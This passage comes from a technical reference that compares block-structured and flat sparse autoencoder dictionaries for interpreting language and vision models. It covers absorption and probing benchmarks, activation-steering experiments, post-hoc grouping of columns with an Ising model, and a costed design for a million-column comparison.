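| Automated descriptions (higher is better) | 86.3 | 87.7 | 88.4 | 83.2 |

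SASA's CE score is 1.3 points below perfect, a shortfall three to four times that of the flat dictionaries. SASA also has the lowest score for automated descriptions. It has the best results by a wide margin on the other five measures.

The absorption tests check whether a concept's own units go quiet when they should be active. The first-letter version comes from a benchmark by David Chanin and colleagues and has three steps:

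1. Train a probe (a linear classifier) on the raw activations to find the direction that means "begins with L".
2. Choose the dictionary's main units for L, at most ten, by how well their values predict the letter.
3. On words that begin with L, measure how much of the activation along the probe direction comes from the main units and how much from other units.

Mean absorption measures the share that other units supply. Full absorption is the share of words on which every main unit is off and one other unit supplies at least 40 percent. The family version replaces letters with ten concept families in ordinary text, such as weekdays, colours and countries.

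Member prediction tests whether the units that detect a family also reveal which member is present. A classifier must name the weekday or colour from the values of one block or of up to six flat columns. The last row uses a test from SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark suite for sparse autoencoders. In this test, a language model describes a unit from examples, then uses that description to predict which new passages activate the unit.

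In the table, the Matryoshka dictionary has the most first-letter absorption of the four, which looks odd because Bussmann and colleagues designed nested dictionaries to reduce absorption. It also has the most, or within two points of the most, at every other width when 120 or 240 columns are active. Either the nested baseline is poorly tuned or the test behaves unexpectedly on GPT-2, and both possibilities weaken the comparison a little.

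### Other widths and sparsities

The first-letter result depends heavily on the setting. Dalili and Mahdavi repeated the test at three widths, each with 60, 120 and 240 active dimensions. SASA had the lowest mean absorption in four of these nine settings, and in two of the four its lead was smaller than the variation between seeds. The main comparison uses the setting where SASA leads by most. With the same 120 active dimensions but 12,288 or 49,152 columns, TopK had lower mean absorption than SASA (13.8 against 15.1 percent and 13.2 against 16.6 percent, respectively). However, SASA had the lowest full absorption in eight of the nine settings.

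On concept families, SASA had the lowest mean absorption in all nine settings. Each cell gives SASA's figure and then that of the best flat dictionary:

| Columns | 60 active dimensions | 120 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,288 | 5.5 / 43.4 | 25.5 / 49.7 | 36.6 / 59.1 |
| 24,576 | 5.5 / 32.0 | 23.9 / 46.4 | 45.7 / 54.3 |
| 49,152 | 13.7 / 29.1 | 31.5 / 49.6 | 58.1 / 58.6 |

SASA's lead shrinks with each doubling of width at all three sparsities. With 240 active dimensions, it falls from 22.5 points to 8.6 and then to half a point. Two doublings are too few to extrapolate to a million columns, and the widest dictionaries may be further from convergence. Still, the trend is some evidence against the expectation that blocks will matter more at frontier scale.

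The individual figures are noisy. TopK's 52.7 percent in the main comparison has a standard deviation of 18 points across seeds. SASA's full family absorption at 24,576 columns rises from 0.8 to 10.9 percent and then falls back to 0.8 as the number of active dimensions increases. At 12,288 columns with blocks of eight, mean family absorption jumps from 5.1 to 50.5 percent when the number of active dimensions doubles. Such jumps are plausible because the test averages over only ten families, and adding or dropping one main unit can change a family's score a lot.

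The rows of the table show another pattern: SASA's family absorption rises steeply with the number of active blocks. Matching active dimensions gives SASA a sixth as many active units as the flat dictionaries, so part of its advantage could come simply from having few of them. The 12,288-column runs allow a rough comparison at a similar number of active units:

| Dictionary | Active units | CE score | Mean family absorption | Member prediction |
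|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 30 | 98.7% | 46.8% | 51.6% |
| BatchTopK | 30 | 98.8% | 37.3% | 48.5% |
| Matryoshka | 30 | 98.7% | 26.5% | 52.7% |
| SASA | 40 | 99.3% | 36.6% | 68.0% |

SASA's mean absorption is now in the middle of the range for flat dictionaries, while its CE score is the highest. It still leads in member prediction and full absorption. At 24,576 columns, SASA with 40 active blocks has a full family absorption of 0.8 percent, compared with 18 to 30 percent for flat dictionaries with 60 active columns. So the blocks for a family rarely switch off entirely, but when many blocks are active, other blocks supply much of the signal.

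### Is it the blocks or the recipe?

Besides its block structure, SASA uses signed codes, normalised inputs and a learning-rate warm-up, all of which its flat baselines lack. The normalisation may matter, because tokens with very large activations dominate the squared error on raw activations. The obvious control is SASA's own code with $b = 1$, but the smallest published block size is two.

Pairs are a fairly good substitute because they differ from the blocks of six only in size. In the main GPT-2 setting, mean first-letter absorption was 21.7 percent for TopK, 13.9 for pairs and 11.3 for blocks of six. Pairs therefore achieve three quarters of the improvement over TopK, so a good part of it may come from signed codes or normalised inputs. Family absorption was 43.4 percent for pairs, barely better than the Matryoshka dictionary's 46.4, but 23.9 for blocks of six. Most of this improvement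 seems to come from block size, although the way the test scores a block also contributes, as explained below.

Member prediction lies in between. At 12,288 columns and 120 active dimensions, with the classifier using up to 24 columns, TopK scored 84.4 percent, pairs 92.4 percent and blocks of six 95.7 percent.

The Mistral-7B comparison controls for much less, since its ReLU SAE is wider and was trained on more tokens. SASA had lower first-letter absorption, with mean absorption of 25.9 percent against the ReLU SAE's 66.1 and full absorption of 4.4 percent against 17.0. But the ReLU SAE has 285 active columns per token, while SASA has 80 active dimensions. On GPT-2, BatchTopK's mean absorption rose from 9.1 to 32.4 percent when Dalili and Mahdavi raised the number of active columns from 60 to 240, so the difference in sparsity alone could account for much of the gap. The result shows that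 SASA works on a 7-billion-parameter model, but it provides little evidence about the effect of using blocks.

### What counts as one unit

In a flat dictionary, the obvious unit to test is the column. For a block, a test can use its length, one of its coordinates or all $b$ of them, and can compare the block with one flat column or several. These choices can change which dictionary scores better.

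The first-letter absorption test scores individual coordinates, even for SASA. For example, a block might supply 60 percent of the signal for the letter L on a word where all the main units are off. If one coordinate carries all of it, the test counts full absorption. If the block's axes are rotated so that its six coordinates carry 10 percent each, the block still adds the same vector to the reconstruction, but no coordinate reaches the 40 percent threshold, and the test no longer counts it. Mean absorption misses it too, because it sums at most three absorbing units and requires their total to reach 40 percent. Coordinate scoring can therefore miss absorption by a block, so first-letter figures for SASA and for flat dictionaries are not strictly comparable.

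The family test avoids this by scoring the whole contribution of a block, but it introduces another bias, because one main unit is then six columns for SASA and one for the others. A flat dictionary could have a perfect column for each of the twelve months. If the family test keeps the limit of ten main units, two of those months have no main unit, and the test gives about 17 percent full absorption, even though someone detecting months with this dictionary would use all twelve columns. A SASA block that holds all the months passes easily.

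**Sparse probing** means training a classifier on a handful of units, and member prediction is one example. When the days of the week lie on a ring, the length of the block shows only that some day is present. A linear classifier can identify all seven days from two coordinates, because the days are the corners of a seven-sided polygon and a straight line can separate each corner from the rest. Six flat columns that each fire on a different day are also enough, since all six are off on the seventh.

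However, the published test would reject those six columns. A unit qualifies only if it fires on at least half of the family's examples, and a column for Monday fires on about a seventh of them. The rule selects flat columns that respond to weekdays in general, which are the least likely to distinguish one day from another. At 12,288 columns and 30 active dimensions, the accuracy of all three flat dictionaries stayed exactly the same when Dalili and Mahdavi raised the limit from six columns to 24. This suggests that no family had more than six eligible columns.

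In the main comparison, raising the limit to 24 columns cut SASA's lead from 17.3 points to 8.1 (94.8 percent against 86.7). The test shows, as intended, that a single block that detects a family usually also encodes the member, while flat columns that detect a family often don't. It does not show that the flat dictionary lacks the information. Choosing the six columns that best predict the member would test that, using the existing dictionaries.

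In the evaluation of automated descriptions, SASA's score is based on the length of a block's contribution, so it doesn't reflect what the block's coordinates encode. The strongest examples can also mislead the model that writes the description. One GPT-2 block responds to days, months, years and seasons, but the five passages that activate it most all contain weekdays, so a description based on them would cover only weekdays. Another block was automatically labeled "titles and awards related to sports and competitions", although one of its three clusters consists of sports such as football and hockey.

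It would be fairer to base each description on examples from all parts of a block, and the judge could also predict where in the block a new passage falls. Scoring single coordinates would not help, since the axes are arbitrary. The average per unit also does not reflect how many descriptions a person has to read. The SASA dictionary needs 4,096 descriptions at 83 percent accuracy, and a flat one needs 24,576 at 86 to 88 percent. Whether the extra accuracy justifies reading six times as many descriptions depends on the use.

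### Recovering known shapes

Synthetic data have a known ground truth, unlike real activations. On the sums of lines and curved shapes described earlier, the block designs of Fel and colleagues came close to perfect recovery, while a flat TopK dictionary had an $R^2$ of about 0.53.

Much of this gap comes from the scoring, which is based only on the single unit that best matches each feature. A single column can't reproduce a circle, however well the dictionary as a whole has learned it. At best it captures half the variance with signed codes and a quarter with non-negative ones. The 64 curved shapes in these data span an average of about 2.75 dimensions each. If their variance is spread evenly around the origin, a flat dictionary that reproduced every line perfectly would still score only about 0.7 with signed codes, or 0.6 with non-negative ones. The observed 0.53 is not far below that.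 A fair comparison would score the flat dictionary using as many columns per feature as a block has. On similar data, the better of the two grouping methods that Jerpelea and Ananthram tried closed about 70 percent of the gap between flat columns and blocks.

Two changes in the same experiment show that methods score higher on this test when they more closely match the process that generated the data. Decoding the mixture of factor analyzers additively raised its score from 0.38 to 0.88, and SMixAE improved with the signed codes and block selection described earlier. Fel and colleagues call the additive version of the mixture a heuristic because it no longer corresponds to a coherent probability model.

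Data like these can test whether training finds blocks when they exist, and a method that fails here is unlikely to succeed on a real network. But they can't show that a language model contains such blocks, or how common they are. The average depends heavily on the share of curved shapes, which the experimenter chooses. If one feature in twenty were curved instead of one in two, the ceiling for single columns would be about 0.96, and the flat dictionary could look nearly as good as the blocks.

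A few structures in real networks are understood well enough to serve as a middle ground. InceptionV1, an older image classifier, has a family of neurons that detect curves at different angles. Individual neurons and flat columns each cover a narrow range of angles, but Fel and colleagues found one block of 16 that stays active through the full circle. Three periodic patterns, repeating once, twice and three times per turn, account for 89 percent of its variance. Some of the original neurons read the second pattern, which explains why they respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees. This result is good evidence that a block can be more informative than the columns it replaces, though the structure was known in advance and the experiment doesn't show how many such structures a network has.

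The block dictionaries for DINOv3 offer a less direct test. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, Fel and colleagues picked the unit whose code best detected the class. Blocks had higher F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) than single columns at every number of active units, and the gap grew with block size. But like the description-length plots, this comparison holds the number of active units fixed, which gives blocks more active dimensions than the flat baseline. The results might differ if the active dimensions were equal.

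They also report that, with 64 active units, the map of where concepts fire across an image varied about five times less between neighbouring patches for blocks of four than for single columns. This would be expected if each block represents a whole object and each column only part of one. However, coarser maps also score as smoother, and a useless unit that fires equally everywhere would have a perfectly smooth map.

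### Steering, and the comparison with probes

Even a dictionary that beats every flat SAE may not be useful, because simpler tools exist for most of these tasks. Someone with a few hundred labelled examples of months can train a linear probe to detect them. They can also make a model talk about months by prompting it, or by adding a direction computed from the same examples to its activations.

Dalili and Mahdavi tested steering on Mistral-7B with their blocks of eight. For both weekdays and months, they chose the block whose length best separated the names from other tokens. The test prompts repeat a sentence and stop before the name, as in "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". When they removed the weekday block's subspace from the activation at "Monday", the total probability of weekday names as the next word fell from 90.0 to 45.2 percent. For months, it fell from 86.1 to 40.9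 percent. Removing other blocks or random subspaces of the same size changed these probabilities by less than two points. About half of the probability remains after the removal, so the rest of the information must lie outside the block or have reached other positions before layer 8.

In the opposite experiment, they replaced the name with an unrelated noun such as "lamp" and added the block's average contribution on real names. At twice its normal strength, this raised the probability of month names from 5.6 to 78.7 percent and of weekday names from 5.0 to 80.1 percent. The controls reached at most 11.3 percent. In sentences about weekdays, the month vector raised the probability of month names from 0.6 to 56.8 percent.

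These effects are large and specific, but the experiment doesn't test what is distinctive about a block. The score sums the probabilities of all twelve months, and the added vector is an average, so it is a single direction. A good flat column might do as well, and so might the difference between the mean activation on months and on other words, but the experiment includes neither. A stronger test would move the code within the block from March to April and check whether the model switches months. Fel and colleagues did something like this with an image generator, moving through one block's codes to produce a range of hats or coffees, but their evidence is a set of pictures, not a score.

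A benchmark for steering concepts with many members now exists. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, compare ten methods on six concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years) in four models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. A method first proposes a region of activation space for the concept. The test then draws random points $p$ from the region and blends each one into the model's activation $x$,

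$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,p,$$

while the model answers an unrelated instruction. A second language model judges whether the concept appears, whether the text is fluent and whether it still follows the instruction. A fourth score, diversity, measures how evenly the answers cover the concept's members and categories, so a method that only ever produces dogs does badly on animals. Each score runs from 0 to 2. The final score is their harmonic mean, which one poor score pulls down sharply.

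No block dictionary took part, but flat SAEs did, along with the mixture of factor analyzers. These are some of the final scores:

| Method | All concepts, Gemma 3 1B | Days, Gemma 3 27B | Days, Llama 3.1 8B | Days, Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat SAE, best columns | 0.99 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| Difference in means, one direction | 1.04 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 1.40 | 1.51 | 0.32 | 1.55 |
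| Linear probe | 1.54 | 1.79 | 1.80 | 1.71 |
| Principal components | 1.58 | 1.79 | 1.78 | 1.70 |
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

The flat SAEs score 0.4 to 1.2 points below linear probes in every comparison. The location of the sampled region could explain this gap, so the gap doesn't necessarily show that single directions are the wrong unit. The probe and the principal components sample around the concept's mean activation, whereas the SAE's region passes through the origin. So does the region of the one-direction method, which scores almost the same as the SAE in all four columns of the table. When Appapogu and colleagues moved the centre of the better methods to the origin, those methods' scores dropped too. On Gemma 3 1B, points scattered in random directions around the concept's mean scored 1.39, well above the SAE. This baseline did much worse on the other models, so the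 directions do matter there.

A block dictionary would probably meet the same problem, since a block's subspace also passes through the origin. To use the benchmark on blocks, one would give every method the same centre, such as its average contribution on examples of the concept. The blending step needs changing as well. It replaces part of the whole activation, but a block is supposed to hold only one of several concepts present on a token. The natural edit replaces that block's contribution and leaves the others alone:

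$$x' = x - D_g z_g + D_g z_g'.$$

The benchmark already tests each method at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 dimensions, so it could compare a block of four directly with the four best flat columns. But it is small, with five test prompts and one layer per model, and its judge doesn't always agree with people.

For days of the week, Appapogu and colleagues also fitted a smooth curve through the means of the seven days. The curve scored 1.93 on Gemma 3 27B, higher than prompting, but 1.71 on Llama 3.1 8B, lower than the linear probe. So following a known curve can beat sampling from a flat subspace, at least on some models. A block supplies only the subspace, so the user would still have to find the curve inside it.

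Probes see labels during training, an advantage these comparisons don't account for. A dictionary is most valuable when nobody knows which concept to look for, but the SASA steering experiment and the SAE entry in *MAXBENCH* both used labelled examples to choose their units. Once those examples exist, training a probe takes almost no compute. On Gemma 3 1B, results were mixed on whether dictionaries trained on general text cover members missing from the examples better than a probe does. Steering with SAE columns produced 36 mentions of animals absent from the examples, against 66 for the probe. The mixture of factor analyzers, also trained on general text, produced 61 such mentions for animals and 65 for countries, where the probe produced 28.

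Member prediction on GPT-2 lacks a probe comparison. A classifier on all 768 raw coordinates would show how much of the available information SASA's 86.2 percent represents. If that classifier reached 88 percent, the six numbers from one block would be a very good summary of the activations, but if it reached 99 percent, the block would be discarding a good deal of information.

### Which measures would reveal a real advantage

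A useful measure should be able to favour either structured or flat dictionaries, and a good score on it should matter to someone. The measures rank roughly as follows on these two criteria.

1. **Changing one member of a concept into another**, such as March into April, while the rest of the model's output stays the same. This uses the coordinates inside a block, which is where blocks claim their advantage, and it tests what the model does with them. A flat dictionary can compete by swapping columns. The edits should have equal dimensions, and a probe trained on the same labels should take part. The robot study described earlier comes closest, and there the blocks needed fewer units but more dimensions.
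2. **Member prediction**, provided that each dictionary may use whichever columns predict the member best. It is cheap and hard to game, but a dictionary can contain information that the model never uses.
3. **Family absorption**, scored on whole units. Someone monitoring a model for a concept needs to know whether the detector has holes. The two dictionaries should have the same number of columns in their main units, and the comparison should cover several numbers of active units, because the ranking changes with them.
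4. **Automated descriptions**, with examples from all parts of a block. Current scores count against blocks for reasons unrelated to whether a person could understand them.
5. **CE score.** At equal active dimensions it can hardly favour blocks, so it works better as a condition to meet than as a contest. A dictionary that loses too much of the model's behaviour can't explain it, whatever its other scores.
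6. **Recovery of synthetic shapes.** This is worth running before anything else, because it is quick and exposes broken training, but a win says little about real models.

First-letter absorption is a good test of whether blocks harm the representation of simple concepts, because letters are closer to ordinary one-dimensional features than to rings. SASA passes in most settings, but its lead in the main comparison is weak evidence until the scoring of single coordinates changes.

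## A design for a comparison at frontier scale

Nobody has published a comparison of flat and block dictionaries at a million columns. The experiment below is this reference's own proposal for one, built mostly from published practice. It tests whether a block dictionary beats the best flat one at equal compute and, if so, whether the blocks are needed during training, since grouping a flat dictionary's columns after training might give the same benefit.

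### The dictionaries

The block dictionary is the free-column design of Fel and colleagues, with signed codes, a separate encoder and selection by block length, in blocks of 2, 4 and 8. Each of its five competitors removes one possible explanation for a win:

| Baseline | If blocks beat it, the reason isn't |
|---|---|
| Signed flat SAE | signed codes or the training recipe |
| BatchTopK SAE | a weak choice of flat baseline |
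| Matryoshka SAE | lower absorption of the kind that nesting also provides |
| Random groups | the extra coordinates in each unit |
| Flat SAE grouped after training | groups that anyone could find later |

The signed flat SAE uses absolute TopK, which keeps the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values. This is the block rule with $b = 1$, so the two dictionaries can share all their code. Published results on absolute TopK conflict. *AbsTopK* (2025) reports that it outperformed TopK and JumpReLU on four language models, across seven probing and steering tasks and three unsupervised metrics. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that absolute TopK cut reconstruction error by 30 to 40 percent on synthetic data but reconstructed real language and vision activations worse than TopK. It also produced the most stable dictionaries of those tested. The same paper suggests that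 differences in training may explain the conflict. If so, the training recipe can reverse the ranking of two flat dictionaries, and it could do the same to a flat and a block dictionary.

For the ordinary flat SAE, BatchTopK is more convenient than JumpReLU because it hits a target number of active columns without tuning a penalty. Unlike the block dictionary, it has non-negative codes and selects across a whole batch. Fel and colleagues leave batch-level selection of blocks to future work. If BatchTopK beats the signed flat SAE, the experiment also needs a block dictionary with batch-level selection.

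The random-group control takes some care. In a block dictionary trained from scratch, the groups are already random at the start, because the columns haven't learned anything yet. Shuffling them at that point changes nothing. The shuffle has to come after the columns have learned:

1. Take the finished signed flat SAE and deal its columns at random into blocks of four.
2. Freeze the decoder and train only the encoder for another 400 million tokens, now selecting whole blocks.
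3. Repeat both steps with the groups found by the method in the next part, giving the random blocks the same mix of common and rare columns.

The two retrained dictionaries have identical columns, so any difference between them comes from which columns share a block. Freezing the decoder stops the random blocks from gradually turning into real ones. The shuffled model in the Group SAE paper never recovered its pairs, but a model with signed codes and a longer training run might.

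Random groups can also be used without retraining. Scoring four random columns of the flat dictionary as one unit shows how much a measure rises just because the unit has four coordinates.

### Grouping flat columns after training

This baseline tests whether structure has to be learned during training. It comes from Bhalla and colleagues, who first asked how much of a curved shape a flat SAE captures.

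They built synthetic data from 48 known shapes of eight kinds, such as circles, spheres and helices, embedded in 128 dimensions, with four shapes in each test sample. They trained TopK SAEs of 512 columns with 3 to 25 active. To score a shape, they picked about as many columns as the shape has dimensions and measured how much of the shape those columns reproduced. The score peaked at around four active columns. When fewer were active, unrelated shapes had to share columns. When many more were active, redundant columns fired on every point, and no small group accounted for a whole shape.

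They then trained five kinds of flat SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on nine concepts, including temperature, age, colours and years. Explained variance kept rising well after the number of columns passed the dimension of the shape. In most SAEs, some columns fired on years with a particular last digit, and others tracked the decade.

To put the pieces back together, Bhalla and colleagues look only at which columns fire. Let $u_i$ be $+1$ if column $i$ is active on a token and $-1$ if it isn't. They fit an Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets, to these on-off patterns:

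$$p(u) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,u_i u_j + \sum_i h_i u_i\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often column $i$ fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between columns $i$ and $j$ given all the others, which a correlation can't separate from indirect links. For example, a column for weekdays and a column for clock times may fire together only because both appear in timetables. If a third column detects timetables, the coupling between the first two drops to about zero.

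The rest of the procedure has three steps:

1. Fit the couplings by predicting each column's state from all the others, with a penalty that sets weak couplings to zero.
2. Run Louvain community detection, a standard algorithm for finding densely linked groups in a network, on the absolute values of the couplings.
3. Keep a group only if a few principal components carry most of the variance of its codes, as they would for a low-dimensional shape.

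Step 2 uses absolute values because columns that share a shape can have positive couplings if they fire together, or negative couplings if each covers its own part of the shape. Real SAEs mix these two patterns, which makes the groups less distinct, so step 3 is needed to discard false groups.

The evidence that this works is encouraging but thin. On nine Llama columns, three each for colours, days and temperature, Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one column fires when another does) separated the three concepts most cleanly. Similarity of direction and correlation of strength both failed. The full procedure, on a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 columns, recovered temperature, colours and political bias, but Bhalla and colleagues give examples but no success rate. They call the approach a workaround. In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post about the same work, Goodfire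 doubts that it is the most efficient route and mentions new architectures in development.

There is also evidence that a small group of flat columns can recover only part of a shape. In the synthetic test where blocks far outscored a flat dictionary, Fel and colleagues gave the flat dictionary as many of its best-fitting columns as each shape has dimensions. They chose these columns using the true shapes, but the columns still recovered only about half of the variance. (The previous section was therefore wrong to attribute much of the gap to single-column scoring.) Larger groups would recover more, but they would be less compact units.

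### What grouping costs at a million columns

The coupling matrix has $m^2$ entries. Stored in 32-bit numbers, it takes 4.3 GB at 32,768 columns, 4.4 TB at a million, and about 70 TB at four million, not counting the optimizer's working memory.

The amount of data needed grows just as fast. If 64 columns are active per token in a dictionary of 32,768, an average column fires on one token in 512, so two unrelated columns fire together about once in 262,000 tokens. To detect that two columns fire together less often than chance, we need enough tokens to expect at least ten coincidences and see none, which is about 2.6 million. At a million columns, the same test takes 2.7 billion tokens. Columns that fire together more often than chance are much easier to find, because even a few coincidences stand out.

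A smaller version would count coincidences only for pairs of columns that fire together, and keep the 100 strongest partners of each column. This needs less than 1 GB at a million columns, and the Ising model could then be fitted to those pairs alone. It would miss columns that tile a shape without overlapping. Recording near misses, meaning columns that rank just below the cut on a token, might fix this. The column for May probably comes close to firing on "April", even if it never does. Nobody has tested this, so the experiment should first check the smaller version against the full one at 32,768 columns.

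Grouping leaves the code unchanged, so the grouped dictionary has the same reconstruction error and CE score as the flat one. For a fair comparison with blocks of four, each concept's score uses four columns from its group. A second score using the whole group shows how much the four-column limit matters.

### Controls

**Equal tuning.** Every trained design gets the same number of trial runs to choose its learning rate and auxiliary loss. One shared recipe isn't enough, as the SAEs of Bhalla and colleagues show. Bhalla and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ for every design. Doubling the width from 32,768 to 65,536 columns raised the explained variance of JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs at each sparsity they ran at both widths. Explained variance fell for TopK and BatchTopK, for example from 86.1 to 84.8 percent for TopK with 128 active columns. A wider dictionary can always copy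 a narrower one, so the drop must come from training. This drop is about as large as many of the differences between designs.

**Shared activations and normalization.** All dictionaries for a given layer train on the same stored activations in the same order. The activations are scaled once, before storage, so that their average length is $\sqrt{d}$. Dalili and Mahdavi's comparison lacked this control.

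Three seeds per design would give a rough measure of noise. Agreement between seeds should be scored on subspaces as well as columns, because comparing columns alone would be misleading. Bhalla and colleagues found that columns from different SAEs aligned only weakly, even though the coordinates those SAEs gave to one particular shape agreed closely. For absorption, adding concepts may help more than adding seeds, and fifty families would be better than the published ten.

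Before the main runs, the team publishes its concept lists, test prompts, scoring code and the margin that counts as a win. The main measures are how well each dictionary changes one member of a concept into another and how well it predicts which member is present, using the same number of columns for each dictionary. Family absorption and description length are secondary measures. The team also runs every test that uses labels on a linear probe and on the concept's principal components.

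Every comparison also appears twice, once at equal active dimensions and once at equal next-token loss. The second version reduces the number of active columns in the flat dictionary until its loss matches that of the blocks. A dictionary has to win both versions, because a win in only one could come from sparsity alone.

### The grid

The main model is Gemma 2 9B, at the three layers for which *Gemma Scope* provides million-column SAEs. Those SAEs were trained on four times as many tokens as this design allows, so they can't serve as the matched baseline, but they can be used to check whether the new flat SAEs are reasonably well trained. The second model is Llama-3.1-8B, with layer 19 as one of its three layers so that the nine concept sets of Bhalla and colleagues can be used directly.

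A team that preferred Gemma 3 could use the existing *Gemma Scope 2* SAEs as nested baselines. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses them at about 16,000 and 262,000 columns in all five model sizes. At their densest setting, these SAEs have roughly 60 to 150 active columns, close to the range proposed here.

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Width $m$ | 32,768, doubling up to 4,194,304 (eight widths) |
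| Block size $b$ | 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| Active dimensions $sb$ | 64 and 128 |
| Training tokens | 4 billion, with branches at 1 and 2 billion |

At each branch, a copy of the run lowers its learning rate and finishes early, so the scaling fit can use runs trained on different numbers of tokens. The grid must include large widths because the tiling problem raised by Michaud and colleagues may not be visible at 32,768 columns. The concept lists should therefore include rare families as well as months and colours.

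### What it would cost

One dictionary with a million columns ($2^{20}$) on Gemma 2 9B, where $d = 3584$, takes

$$12 \times 3584 \times 2^{20} \times (4 \times 10^9) \approx 1.8 \times 10^{20}$$

Dense training on 4 billion tokens takes $1.8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs. At an assumed $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP/s, about 40 percent of the peak 16-bit speed of an Nvidia H100, that is 125 GPU-hours. Running the language model over the same tokens takes another $7.2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, or 50 GPU-hours.

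Training this dictionary needs about 140 GB of memory, including the encoder's output for a batch, so two 80 GB processors are enough. A dictionary with four million columns needs about 550 GB, which just fits on a machine with eight of these processors.

Training every combination of six designs (the signed flat, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs and three block sizes), eight widths, two sparsities, three layers, two models and three seeds would mean 1,728 runs and about 230,000 GPU-hours. That is roughly the compute used to train GPT-3. Most of it would go into repeating the widest runs, so a sensible plan trains those once and uses narrower dictionaries for everything else:

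| Stage | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning, at 32,768 and 131,072 columns on 1 billion tokens | 96 | 200 |
| Main series: one layer of Gemma 2 9B, all eight widths | 96 | 12,000 |
| Two more seeds, up to 262,144 columns | 96 | 1,400 |
| Two more layers, up to 262,144 columns | 96 | 1,400 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three layers, up to 262,144 columns | 144 | 2,400 |
| A large open-weight model, one million columns | 4 | 1,000 |
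| Producing the activations | – | 300 |

The design includes a stage with a large model because neither Gemma 2 9B nor Llama-3.1-8B is near the frontier. The estimate assumes that this model uses 40 billion parameters per token and has $d = 7168$, with one run each for the signed flat SAE, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and the best block size. Such a model needs several machines just to hold its weights.

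The total, including an allowance for the branches, grouping, random-group runs and evaluation, is a little over 20,000 GPU-hours. This would take about two weeks on 64 GPUs and cost about $60,000 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. *Gemma Scope* used about twice as much compute. The low compute figure for activations depends on storing them, which takes 29 TB per layer for Gemma and 33 TB for Llama. If every run generated its own activations, the total would roughly double.

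The assumed speed may be too high, especially for dictionaries split across processors. At a quarter of that speed, the study would take more than 80,000 GPU-hours. Sparse kernels would reduce the arithmetic, but not necessarily the running time.

So cost is an obstacle to a careful comparison by a university group, but it doesn't explain well why nobody has published even a single block dictionary with a million columns. On these assumptions, one run takes about 175 GPU-hours, including its activations, which is less than a day on eight GPUs. It is harder to write code that splits a dictionary across devices, and to be confident that the result would be worth having.

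### What each result would mean

A lead counts only if it exceeds the margin set in advance and appears in both models.

| Pattern of results | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Blocks beat all five baselines, and the lead holds or grows up to the widest sizes | Blocks, learned during training |
| Blocks beat single flat columns but only tie with the flat SAE grouped afterwards | Post-hoc grouping |
| Blocks beat BatchTopK but only tie with the signed flat SAE | Flat dictionaries, with signed codes |
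| Blocks lead at 32,768 columns, but the lead is gone by a million | Flat dictionaries at frontier scale |
| Blocks win on families such as months and lose on single-direction concepts | Neither in general; the choice depends on the use |
| Random groups score as well as blocks | None, since the measure rewards larger units |
| Probes or principal components beat every dictionary on the labelled tests | None for known concepts |
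| The ranking changes between models or layers | None yet |

If a flat dictionary with post-hoc grouping tied with a block dictionary, the flat one would be the more practical choice, because million-column SAEs already exist and nobody has to choose a block size in advance. But the tie has to hold at a million columns, where grouping is hardest. If the couplings take too much compute or become too noisy at that width, the block dictionary could win just because training already produces its groups, which would be a legitimate advantage.

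Even if the probe row shows dictionaries losing to probes on months and colours, they could still be useful for finding concepts that nobody has listed. To test this, the team could hold back some concept families until all dictionaries are trained and grouped, then check whether any unit already corresponds to them.

Several of these patterns would show up early. A run at 32,768 columns takes about four GPU-hours, so the team can compare blocks with the signed flat SAE, random groups and post-hoc groups in a few hundred GPU-hours total. If blocks do no better than random groups at that width, the measures need fixing before the wider runs start. If blocks only match the signed flat SAE, the wide runs are still worth doing at one block size, because a flat dictionary that wastes columns on tiling would fall behind only as the dictionaries grow.
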